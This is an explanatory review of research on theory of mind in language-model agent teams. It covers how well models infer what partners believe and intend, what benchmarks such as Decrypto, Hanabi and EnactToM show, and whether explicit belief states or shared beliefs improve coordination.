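# Sharing Inferred Beliefs and Goals Between Language-Model Agents: Effects on Coordination and Joint Reasoning

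## What does it mean for one AI agent to tell another what it thinks and wants?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, repeatedly observes a situation, reasons about it, sends messages and acts. Developers often put several agents to work on one task, and each agent then sees only part of it. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give the examples of robots that receive different sensor data and coding agents that inspect different files. Each agent therefore has to learn something about the others. It can infer what another agent knows or wants by watching what that agent does. Agents can also write to each other, and a message may name an action ("search room 3") or state what the sender believes and wants. Researchers want to know whether stating beliefs and goals helps a team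 work better, and what happens when the beliefs are wrong.

In a hypothetical example, two agents, A and B, are looking for a lost key in a house with four rooms. Each sees only the room it is in and the corridor outside. In room 1, A finds a note that reads "spare key: desk drawer, room 3". A then sees B enter room 3, come out a moment later with nothing, and walk to room 4. A does not know what B saw in room 3 or why it left.

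### One cycle of an agent

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. An agent built on a language model consists of the model and a harness, which is ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, keeps track of the task and runs this loop without a human in it. The model keeps no memory between calls, so whatever A has learned about B during the search must be in the text of A's prompt.

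For A, one cycle could run like this:

1. A observes. The harness puts into words what A can see: the note, and B's short visit to room 3.
2. A infers B's mental state. The model reads the description and concludes that B had no time to open a drawer, saw no key and probably thinks room 3 is empty.
3. A chooses a message, or decides to send none.
4. A acts. It walks to room 3, say, or stays to finish room 1.
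5. A reads the reply. The harness adds B's answer to A's next prompt, and the cycle starts again.

The conclusion in step 2 is an inferred mental state, and it may be false. For example, B may have gone to fetch a lamp and plan to come back. Some designs have no separate step for this inference, and in others the agents never send each other messages.

### Theory of mind

Step 2 relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes, wants or intends and to use that to predict what they will do. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour.

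Premack and Woodruff showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah short films of a human actor in a cage struggling to get bananas. She then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She was right in 21 of 24 trials and made all three errors on a single problem, in which the actor had to take cement blocks out of a box. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah ascribed both a purpose (he wants the bananas) and knowledge (he knows how to get them) to the actor. They also considered a more modest explanation, which they called empathy, in which Sarah put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. She would then need to understand what the actor wants, but not what he knows.

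The same gap can mislead A. If A predicts B's actions by asking what it would do in B's place, using everything A has read, it will expect B to go straight to the desk drawer, even though B has never seen the note. Psychologists test for this kind of error with the false-belief test. A child hears that Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and that his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. The child is then asked where Maxi will look. In the original study, as van Duijn and colleagues report, none of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, against 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the evidence on chimpanzees thirty years after the work with Sarah. They found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but none that they understand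 false beliefs. An agent may likewise be good at inferring its partner's goals but poor at inferring its beliefs.

Mental states can also be about other mental states. Premack and Woodruff give the example "Mary knows that John thinks he will win" and note that people grow uncomfortable after about four such steps. The order of a theory-of-mind inference is the number of mental states nested in it. If agent A infers "B thinks room 3 is empty", that is a first-order inference, while "B thinks that I think the key is in room 1" is second-order.

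Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, turn this into a recursion that a program can run. Their zero-order agent treats the partner as part of the environment and picks whatever action looks best. An agent *i* of order *k* assumes that its partner *j* has order *k* − 1, works out what such a partner would do, and picks the action that fits best with it:

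$$b_i^{(k)} = \pi_j^{(k-1)}\big(s,\, b_j^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad \pi_i^{(k)}\big(s,\, b_i^{(k)}\big) = \arg\max_{a}\, Q\big(s,\, b_i^{(k)},\, a\big)$$

Here *s* is the state of the task, *π* is an agent's rule for choosing actions, *Q* is the expected value to the team of a pair of actions, and *b* is the agent's "belief" about its partner. That belief is only a predicted action, such as "B will go to room 4". The formula leaves out the reason for the move, which is that B thinks room 3 is empty. Researchers can therefore raise the order of theory of mind in an experiment without checking whether their agents got a partner's beliefs right.

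### Beliefs, goals and intentions

*Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001) quotes Premack's later restatement of the 1978 question: "What does he really want? What does he believe? What are his intentions?" A belief is what an agent takes to be true, and it may be incomplete or wrong, like B's supposed belief about room 3. A goal, or desire, is what the agent wants to bring about, here having the key. An intention is a goal the agent has committed to, usually with a plan, such as B's intention to search room 4 now. Agents can agree on two of these and still fail because of the third. If A and B both want the key and both believe it is in room 3, they may both walk there and leave room 4 unsearched, because neither knows what the other intends.

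Computer scientists built belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents long before language models. They took the scheme from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning, which is reasoning that ends in action. The textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* divides practical reasoning into deliberation, which produces an intention, and means-ends reasoning, which settles how to carry it out. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) aimed to connect the theory of these agents with their implementation. Programmers wrote the agents' beliefs, goals and plans explicitly.

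The early languages for messages between agents rested on the same ideas. Two of them, KQML and its successor FIPA, defined types of message by what the participants believe and intend. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, object that such definitions do not suit independent agents that are built differently and cannot see each other's internal representations. The objection also applies to the house with four rooms, because B cannot look inside A to check that A believes what it writes.

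With language models, the messages between agents became ordinary sentences. A FIPA message carries an explicit label, such as "request". *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with "Find out how much item 66A costs!", where the receiver must infer from the wording that this is a request. Beliefs changed too, because a language model contains no list of them that a programmer could edit. A fact typed into the prompt applies to the current session but doesn't alter what the model learned in training. Whether a language model believes or wants anything is disputed. Bădică and colleagues treat that dispute as secondary and keep the old vocabulary to structure what an agent does. In this working sense, agent A "believes" that the key is in room 3 if it reasons and acts as though the key were there.

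Li and colleagues (2023) applied theory of mind to teams of language-model agents in a text-based search-and-rescue game. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, cites that work for signs of collaboration and higher-order theory of mind, but says the field has never had a formal definition of the ability in machines. This matters in practice because "theory of mind" may mean a prompt to predict the partner's next move in one experiment and a probability for each thing the partner might believe in another.

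### Five messages that A could send

Suppose A has finished reading the note and decides to write to B. It has at least five options.

| Kind of message | What A writes | What B still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only | "Search room 3." | Why |
| Belief | "I am 80% sure the key is in room 3." | What the 80% rests on |
| Goal | "I want to finish room 1, then check every desk in the house." | Where A thinks the key is |
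| Evidence | "A note in room 1 reads: spare key, desk drawer, room 3." | What A makes of the note and will do next |
| Inferred mental state | "You probably think room 3 is empty." | Whether A thinks so too |

If A sends only the instruction, B might ignore it because it has just been in room 3, or go back for another glance and miss the drawer again. The belief message gives B evidence to weigh against its own impression. How much weight B should give the 80% depends on whether A's estimates are calibrated, meaning that the things A calls 80% likely turn out true about 80% of the time.

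From a goal message, B learns more about what A will do than about the key, so it can predict several of A's moves and keep out of the way. Goal messages can be hard to distinguish from action-only messages, since "I will search room 3" describes both an action and a very short plan. A goal message usually covers more than the next step, or gives the purpose behind it.

When one agent shares its evidence instead of only its belief, the other can reach a conclusion that neither could have reached alone. Suppose B noticed dents in the carpet of room 3 where a desk once stood, and later found a desk in room 4. If A tells B only "80% sure, room 3", B may turn back. If A sends the text of the note, B can combine it with what it saw and open the drawer in room 4. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) compares reporting probabilities with forwarding facts, and includes a task where combining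 the agents' probabilities loses information needed for the answer.

The last message in the table differs from the others because it is about B's mind, which B can judge better than A can. B can answer "no, I went to get a lamp", and A can drop its mistaken belief. The word "probably" also shows that A is unsure of its inference. Bădică and colleagues describe ToM-agent, a design that stores an inferred belief separately from the agent's confidence in it, so that later conversation can change either.

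Agents that write freely mix these kinds. *CommCP* (2026) lists shared observations, coordination of actions and reallocation of tasks among the usual contents of messages between language-model agents. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), agents running on Google's Gemini proposed a joint target in 39.1% of their messages, assigned an action to a teammate in 41.1% and coordinated timing in 35.7%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some messages did more than one of these things. For agents running on Gemma, another Google model, the figures were 30.6%, 31.1% and 21.7%.

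### Modelling a partner without telling it

An agent can infer what its partner thinks without sending the partner a message about it, though accounts of "agents with theory of mind" can easily conflate the two. For example, A can conclude that B thinks room 3 is empty, say nothing, and search the drawer itself. Mu and colleagues built their agents this way. One module predicts the partner's next action, the harness adds the prediction to the agent's own prompt, and a second module picks a move that fits. In one of their tasks, two agents choose between two options at the same moment, and each earns five points if the choices differ and nothing if they match. The agents can't communicate, so the prediction reaches the partner only through what the agent does.

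A could also use its inference about B to shape a message without stating the inference. For example, if A expects B to dismiss a bare "search room 3", it could send the text of the note instead. Or A might say "80% sure, room 3" without considering what B thinks. An experiment that gives agents both a partner model and a richer channel at the same time cannot show which one helped.

Sharing an inference also affects what happens when it is wrong. B can correct A's false inference only if A states it, but B or another agent on the team might then take it for a fact.

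### Two meanings of "action-only"

Researchers who claim that sharing beliefs or goals helps must specify the baseline. The baseline is often "action-only" agents, a term with two meanings. It can mean agents that send no messages and learn about each other only by observing actions. It can also mean agents whose messages each name a proposed or chosen action and nothing else.

Silent agents are the more common baseline in recent benchmarks. *AgentWorld* (2026) silences agents by disabling the chat and message tools. It also tests a variant in which silent agents first receive a shared plan written by humans. In that variant, an agent with a fixed assignment could stall on a step that depended on another agent, with no way to repair the plan. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* removed communication, memory and reasoning one at a time, and removing communication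 hurt coordination most for both models. It changed general progress in the environment far less, from 13.8% down to 11.6% for Gemini and from 7.3% up to 8.3% for Gemma. This is good evidence that agents coordinate better when they can talk, but it doesn't show whether sharing beliefs and goals contributed, because the silenced agents also lost the ability to give instructions such as "you take the left side".

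Shi and colleagues use "action-only" in the other sense, for messages that contain only an action. In each round of their maze task, the speaker on one team sends the action it considers most likely to be correct, while the speaker on the other sends a probability for every possible action. Both teams communicate, so any difference between them comes from what the messages contain. An action-only team is harder to beat than one that sends no messages, and the probabilities that pretrained language models wrote were often no better than action-only messages until the researchers corrected them.

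*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) traces a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two agents, in which each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Without messages, one agent returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. With messages, one agent announced that it would defect in the current round and added, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward". Both later went back to cooperating. Because the message both announced an action and stated a goal, comparing the games with and without messages can't show which part restored cooperation. Testing that would require another pair of agents who can announce their moves but say nothing else.

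## How accurately do language models infer what a partner knows and intends?

Most tests of theory of mind in language models are short stories followed by a question, modelled on the false-belief test about Maxi and his chocolate. The story includes the chocolate's current location, but to pass, the model must answer based on where Maxi last saw it.

Newer models do well at basic inferences about what others believe. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was almost always right and showed no "curse of knowledge", the tendency to credit others with what one knows oneself. Of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini answered based on the real state of affairs instead of what the characters believed, while GPT-4o sometimes mixed up whether a character was keeping track of a position or an object.

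Passing a theory-of-mind test is still weak evidence of how a model will behave in a team. Books contain many examples of people acting on what others think, and *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) argues that models can learn from them to imitate theory of mind with simple rules of thumb. Researchers responded with balanced sets of new questions that could not have been in the training text. On one such test, the scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B fell to slightly above chance, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

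The story is also simpler than a team task. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes models' success on it to a general mechanism for detecting that two states of affairs differ, which models also use in tasks about photos and computer code. That mechanism is enough for the story, where Maxi's belief goes out of date once. In a team, B's beliefs can change with every room it enters and every message it reads, and the study did not test repeated updates. The story also ends with a question about the belief that matters. During the search for the key, nobody asks A what B believes about room 3, so A has to notice by itself that B never saw the note and then act on that.

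### Reporting a belief and acting on it

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal from functional theory of mind. An agent has literal theory of mind if it can correctly report or predict what a partner believes, wants or will do, and functional theory of mind if it chooses actions that suit that particular partner. It is not safe to assume that a language model will use its prediction of a partner's move, although researchers who test people assume this of their subjects.

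Literal theory of mind is easy to score as the share of correct predictions. For functional theory of mind, Riemer and colleagues use regret, the reward an agent misses over *T* rounds by not playing the best response to its partner:

$$\Delta_{\text{Functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

Here *r\** is what the best response would have earned in round *t*, and *r* is what the agent earned. In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so an agent that picks at random has a regret of about 1 point per round.

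| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| Simple learning program without a language model | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Llama-2 almost always predicted that the opponent would play Rock again, but still chose its own moves more or less at random. Better predictions would not have fixed this, since a later model, Llama-3 70B, still had a regret of 0.238 when the researchers told it the opponent's next move. DeepSeek's reasoning model played well but predicted poorly. It played worse against an opponent that reacted to its moves, and its regret rose to 0.906.

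*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks, which, unlike Rock, Paper, Scissors, involve messages and private knowledge. Each agent in a simulated house knows different facts, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might have to put a bowl on a table while another has to confirm that it is there. The second agent can confirm only what it has seen or heard about, so the first has to make sure that it finds out. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could solve when everyone had all the private facts, which rules out poor navigation as the main cause of failure. They counted a task as solved if the objects ended up as required. Afterwards they asked each agent what the others knew, much as Li and colleagues questioned their search-and-rescue agents.

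On the hard half of the tasks, seven models passed an average of 45.0% of the belief questions but completed only 3.3% to 8.3% of their attempts. No model solved any task in all three attempts. These scores are low partly because the program that generated the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that similar models had failed. On the standard half, Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of its attempts but passed only 27.5% of the belief questions, so a low score on belief questions doesn't rule out good teamwork.

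### Guessing what others will make of a hint

Some games are hard to play well without thinking about what others know. In Decrypto, a word game, Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code and gives one public hint for each digit, such as "Zeus" for the digit 3, which stands for thunder. Bob and Eve each try to work out the code, but Eve sees only the hints and all earlier codes, not the keywords. Alice therefore needs hints that are clear to Bob, who knows the keywords, but obscure to Eve.

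Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, stopped the game after Alice's hints and had the model playing Alice predict Eve's guess. Eve cracked the code on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted a correct guess on nearly every turn, including reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve can only guess at random, and even when the prompt stressed that Eve does not know the keywords. This is also a failure of functional theory of mind, because an Alice who expects Eve to crack the code should choose different hints.

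Llama avoided this mistake, although it was less accurate than the others at predicting Eve's exact guess. That measure is misleading because Alice can be right about half the time by always predicting the correct code, without reasoning about Eve.

Lupu and colleagues also adapted a test in which a child opens a Smarties box, finds pencils, and is asked what they thought was inside before opening it, or what another child would think. In their version, a model playing the eavesdropper, Eve, guesses the keywords. It is then shown the real ones and asked, in separate prompts, what it had thought they were or what a second eavesdropper would think. Under lenient scoring, any answer other than the real keywords counts as correct, and most models did well, with Llama slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 and o1. Under strict scoring, the answer has to match Eve's original guess, and no model scored above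 10%. Strict scoring is harsh because the model has to reproduce words that it wrote in a different call and cannot look up. The conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares the models' gaps to those of children under five.

The models also had trouble understanding human partners. In ten games that pairs of people played as Alice and Bob against a Llama model as Eve, the human Bobs won 40%. When language models took Bob's place in replays of these games, Claude 3.7 won 17%, and no other model won more than 7%.

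*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models infer each other's intentions in Hanabi, a fully cooperative card game. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and together they build five coloured stacks in ascending order. A hint may name only the colour or the number of a teammate's cards, so the teammate has to work out why the hint was given at that moment. With each hint, the giver wrote down its reason and predicted how the receiver would interpret the hint, and the receiver wrote down its actual interpretation. Another language model then scored how well the receiver's interpretation matched the giver's reason (the first-order score) and how well the giver's prediction matched the receiver's interpretation (the second-order score).

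| Model | First-order score | Second-order score | Game score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 20.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.7 | 69.8 | 7.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 59.7 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8 | 72.5 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.1 | 68.3 | 30.0 |

All 14 models in the study were better at reading a hint (first-order inference) than at predicting how a teammate would read it (second-order inference). First-order scores also correlated more strongly with game scores (r = 0.76) than second-order scores did (r = 0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize first-order inference, but the correlation is weak support for that, because a more capable model may be better at both inference and card play. A model can also infer well but play poorly. Llama-3.3-70B scored nearly as high as QwQ-32B on first-order inference and ten points higher on second-order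 inference, but QwQ-32B's game score was almost four times as high.

Ordinary software might supply second-order inference if that is the weak point. Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, gave Hanabi players a belief graph, a data structure that records what each player knows about the cards and what each believes about the others' knowledge. They tested it on six single-turn situations. The graph made a difference in only one, which requires second-order inference. In that situation, the player must wait to play a card that a partner has hinted at.

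A weak model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, chose correctly in 80% of trials when its prompt included the correct graph, 12.5% when the graph was outdated, 4.2% when it was false, and 10% when there was no graph. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at around 20% regardless of what the prompt contained. It reached 100% only when a planning program used the graph to rank the possible moves and the model had to choose from the top three. The program had already done most of the inference, so the 100% mainly reflects the planner's ability.

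When Llama 3.1 70B could ignore the planner, it overrode the correct recommendation in 18 of 20 trials, although it chose correctly every time when it had to pick from the shortlist. It did follow the graph itself, choosing correctly in ten of ten trials with a correct graph, six of ten with no graph, and four of ten with a misleading graph. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that a misleading graph is worse than none and report p = 0.011, but that value fits the comparison between the correct and misleading graphs. The difference between a misleading graph and none is only two trials. It is also unclear how much the graph helps over a whole game. Llama's average score rose from 3.4 to 4.5 out of 25 in ten games per condition, which could be chance.

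### Matching a partner without messages

Decrypto and Hanabi both require some skill at the game itself. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) reduces the task to choosing a word. Two agents see the same four words and win if they pick the same one without communicating. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious. In this task, the Schelling point depends on what each agent knows about the other.

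In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose between "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

- If both know each other's profession, the expected choice is "stitches", which fits both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, they should meet on "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, and the tailor knows that.
- If neither knows the other's profession, "bicycle" is the only word that doesn't depend on private knowledge.

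Fourteen models each played against a copy of themselves, for a total of 1,260 games across ten scenarios and three styles of prompt. The prompts always stated who knew what. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the expected word almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. The other models, most of them much smaller, reached it in about 20% to 30% of games when only one player knew. When neither knew, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games if the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and almost never otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

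Rocca and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro label the errors in the written reasoning behind failed games. The mix of errors changed with what the players knew:

| Who knows the other's profession | Most frequent errors in failed games |
|---|---|
| Both | Odd associations between words and professions, or invented rules such as "be original" |
| Only one player | Misstating or ignoring what the other player knows |
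| Neither | Choosing the word for one's own profession as if it were obvious to everyone, often together with a mistake about the other's knowledge |

When only one player knew the other's profession, most failures came from that player. The tailor picked "fabric" or "stitches" without accounting for the surgeon not knowing that a tailor was involved. The surgeon has an easier job, since it will be right if it simply picks its own word. In many other failed games, both players described each other's knowledge correctly but still chose different words. This is another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. The failure labels are provisional because the researchers did not formally check them against human judgement, and the model that assigned them was also the best player. The study also had no human comparison group.

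### How many team failures are failures to model a partner?

A game can be designed so that success depends on theory of mind, but agent teams doing ordinary work fail for many other reasons. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building agent teams, using more than 200 tasks. They worked with six human annotators to develop a taxonomy of failures called MAST. The accompanying dataset contains 1,642 traces, or logs of what the agents wrote and did.

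*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. System design issues include agents that violate their task or role, or have no rule for when to stop. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in coordination, such as one agent ignoring what another wrote. Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks of results.

Inter-agent misalignment is much broader than poor theory of mind. According to *LumiMAS* (2025), it includes conversations that restart and lose their context, agents that drift away from the goal, and agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning. None of these failures requires a false belief about a partner. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that restarted conversations do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied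 MAST to its own agents' logs and found misalignment at a rate of 32.3%. Withholding information accounted for only 0.8% and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%.

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, tried to turn each MAST trace with a misalignment label into a theory-of-mind question. A trace qualified only if it showed a partner with an identifiable role, belief, intention or piece of knowledge, another agent acting without taking it into account, and what a better action would have been. The researchers also had to be able to write a reasonably clear question and answer from the trace.

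In one trace that qualified, a programming agent wrote a time as hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole hour from 0 to 23. The testing agent then tested the schedule without first checking what format the programmer had assumed. A similar trace did not qualify. Its agents had to build a command-line program but drifted towards a graphical one. Because a framework setting had told them to design a graphical interface, it was unclear whether the programmer had misunderstood its partner.

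Of 242 traces, 39 qualified, or 16%. Another 146 could not be converted, 36 had no partner with a relevant mental state, and 21 were ambiguous. Ishfaq and Melo had already excluded 258 traces from mathematics tasks, where the "partner" was a program that only ran code. A messy log can hide a poor partner model, and 28 of the 39 traces came from a single combination of framework and model, so the 16% is not an estimate of how often poor partner models cause failures. Still, the result shows that a developer should not assume better theory of mind would fix a problem reported as "inter-agent misalignment."

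ToMAS cannot yet show how well current models answer these questions, because the researchers tested only a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and scored its answers by word overlap with a reference answer. They also tried to train that model on the 39 items, but used such conservative training settings that the model barely changed.

### Which results are likely to be out of date

Many of these scores come from models that are several generations old. The Rock, Paper, Scissors results for Llama-2 and Mixtral are the oldest, and DeepSeek's reasoning model had already closed that gap against opponents that always play the same move. The newest models with Hanabi scores include GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

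Decrypto found that two newer models, Claude 3.7 and o1, did worse than Llama 3.1, but this does not establish a trend. GPT-5 avoided the curse of knowledge, which is some evidence against one, although it did so in stories rather than in a game. The word-matching games also suggest that capable models now keep track of what one player knows and the other doesn't, since Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always found the right word when only one player knew the other's profession.

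Recent evidence better supports the finding that models have difficulty acting on a correct inference. EnactToM found this in May 2026 in models including GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro still needed a reminder to think about its partner when neither player knew anything about the other. Newer models have since overtaken both, so their scores probably understate what the best agents can do today.

### Wrong inferences that recur

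The most widespread mistake is to assume that a partner knows what the agent itself knows, as Alice did with Eve and the tailor did with the surgeon. Agents also sometimes wrongly assume that a partner doesn't know something, and then waste a message explaining it.

An agent can also know exactly which facts its partner has and still misjudge how the partner will interpret them. Lupu and colleagues show this with two simple programs that play Decrypto using statistics about which words occur together. Two copies of the same program decode each other's hints very well, but two different programs often fail. One program ranks "oil" as the 50th closest word to "fire", while the other doesn't rank it in the first thousand. A language-model agent runs the same risk if it expects a partner built on a different model to interpret hints the way it would.

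Other errors concern what a partner can do or whether it has received information. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failed attempts in their simulated house and attributed 37 to mistakes in handling who knew what and who could do what. One agent repeatedly asked a partner to act in a room that the partner could not enter. In eight attempts, an agent did its own part, such as opening a fridge, but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. In seven, an agent had information that a partner needed but shared it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess.

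Second-order errors are harder to notice because each agent may be right about the task itself. For instance, a player in the word-matching game may know its partner's profession but wrongly think the partner is unaware that the player knows it.

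## Do teams coordinate better when agents keep explicit models of beliefs?

Agents often fail to act on what they infer about a partner, and some make the inference only when prompted to. Developers have therefore made the inference a separate step. In some designs the language model writes down its beliefs every few turns, and in others ordinary software calculates them. A better team score doesn't prove that the beliefs helped, because a written belief also gives the agent a memory, more text to reason in and sometimes more information.

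### A belief state that may have worked as memory

In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) describe an early experiment in which three agents, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, searched five rooms for five bombs. Each bomb had a sequence of one to three colours, and the team had to apply wire cutters of those colours in the right order. Each agent carried cutters in only two of the three colours. In each round, an agent could move, inspect a bomb or use a cutter, and also send a message to the whole team. It saw the contents of its own room and its teammates' locations. Its prompt contained the rules and a history of only the last two rounds.

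In a second version, the agents also kept a written summary of their beliefs about the task and updated it after each observation. For example, after inspecting bomb 1, Alpha changed that bomb's sequence from "unknown" to "red", and the entry stayed in its prompt.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with a written belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to defuse all bombs | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Actions that the rules allowed | 71.8% | 86.1% |
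| Correct about its own knowledge | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| Correct about what a teammate knows (first-order) | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Correct about what a teammate thinks it knows (second-order) | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The last three rows come from questions the researchers asked during the game, such as whether Charlie knew what was in Room 5. With the belief state, GPT-4 did nearly as well as a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error. That program had trained for 45 million steps and needed 11.0 rounds.

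The belief state in Li and colleagues' experiment recorded what the agent itself knew about rooms and bombs, but nothing about its teammates' minds. They named adding the teammates' knowledge as a possible extension. The experiment therefore doesn't show that theory of mind improves collaboration, although Kostka and Chudziak (2026) cite it as a demonstration of this in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

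Memory is a simpler explanation. The notes preserved facts that would otherwise have dropped out of the prompt after two rounds. The share of invalid actions halved, as expected if agents stopped forgetting the rules. Accuracy about the agent's own knowledge rose by 17 points, nearly as much as accuracy about teammates' knowledge. Better memory could also explain much of the first-order gain, since an agent that remembers Charlie's visit to Room 5 can work out that Charlie has seen the bomb there. Second-order accuracy rose by only five points.

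The experiment didn't separate the effects of memory and theory of mind, because it had no team whose prompts contained the whole game so far. Current models can easily fit that history in a prompt, so the advantage of a written summary may be smaller today. Each condition also had only three trials. Every team could send messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a belief state would help agents that don't send them.

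### Private notes about teammates

Kostka and Chudziak did give their agents a place to write about each other. Three agents supplied the districts of a simulated city, one with food, one with medicine and one with security. Each district used ten units of a resource per turn and began to lose health when its stock fell below 20. The team's score was the average health of the districts after seven turns per agent. Every agent posted a "Response" that the others could read, containing its location, its stock, its plans and any requests. The four versions of the experiment differed in what an agent wrote privately before it acted:

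- In the baseline, it wrote nothing private.
- With "Beliefs on Others", it wrote what it expected the other two agents to do, based on their roles and past behaviour.
- With "Internal Beliefs", it wrote its own view of the game. Software translated this into logical rules and checked them for contradictions, and the agent had up to three attempts to fix any.
- In the last version, it filled in both fields.

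No version was best for all five models. GPT-4o scored high with all four versions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well, so the extra fields may have had little room to improve their scores. The small model Llama 3.1 8B did best with "Beliefs on Others" alone and got worse when the researchers added "Internal Beliefs". GPT-3.5 improved when it had both fields, and GPT-4o-mini's results fluctuated. The weaker models often predicted their teammates' actions wrongly and coordinated badly as a result.

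These differences are tentative because Kostka and Chudziak report confidence intervals but no formal significance tests. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Where "Beliefs on Others" did help, the benefit may have come more from the extra reasoning than from its focus on other agents. A fair comparison would give the baseline agents a private field of the same length for thinking about something else, such as their own route.

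### Seeing a partner, sharing knowledge and predicting

The city agents could read each other's plans, which left less for a private prediction to add. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, took the messages away. Two agents, one playing a robot and the other a simulated human, worked through 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. They knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects, and each kept a record of where it had last seen them. The researchers switched three additions on and off independently:

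- **Seeing the partner.** While the two are in the same room, each agent reads a short description of what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple_0". It also receives whatever its partner can currently see.
- **Sharing object knowledge.** While the two are in the same room, software synchronises their records, so each learns the location of every object that the other has found. The records don't show which agent an entry came from.
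- **Predicting the partner.** Before choosing its own action, each agent must state what it thinks its partner will do next.

They ran all eight combinations with four language models. DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful of the four, produced these results:

| Information available | Tasks completed, without prediction | Tasks completed, with prediction | Simulation steps, without prediction | Simulation steps, with prediction |
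|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own observations only | 82.3% | 75.2% | 3,857 | 5,486 |
| Shared object knowledge | 82.2% | 75.6% | 2,951 | 4,249 |
| Sight of the partner | 83.6% | 78.4% | 3,112 | 3,927 |
| Both | 82.4% | 80.0% | 2,794 | 3,551 |

Sharing object knowledge made DeepSeek 23% faster and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 25% faster, with almost no change in how many tasks they completed. The agents were faster because sharing observations reduced the time they spent searching, and neither had to model the other's mind.

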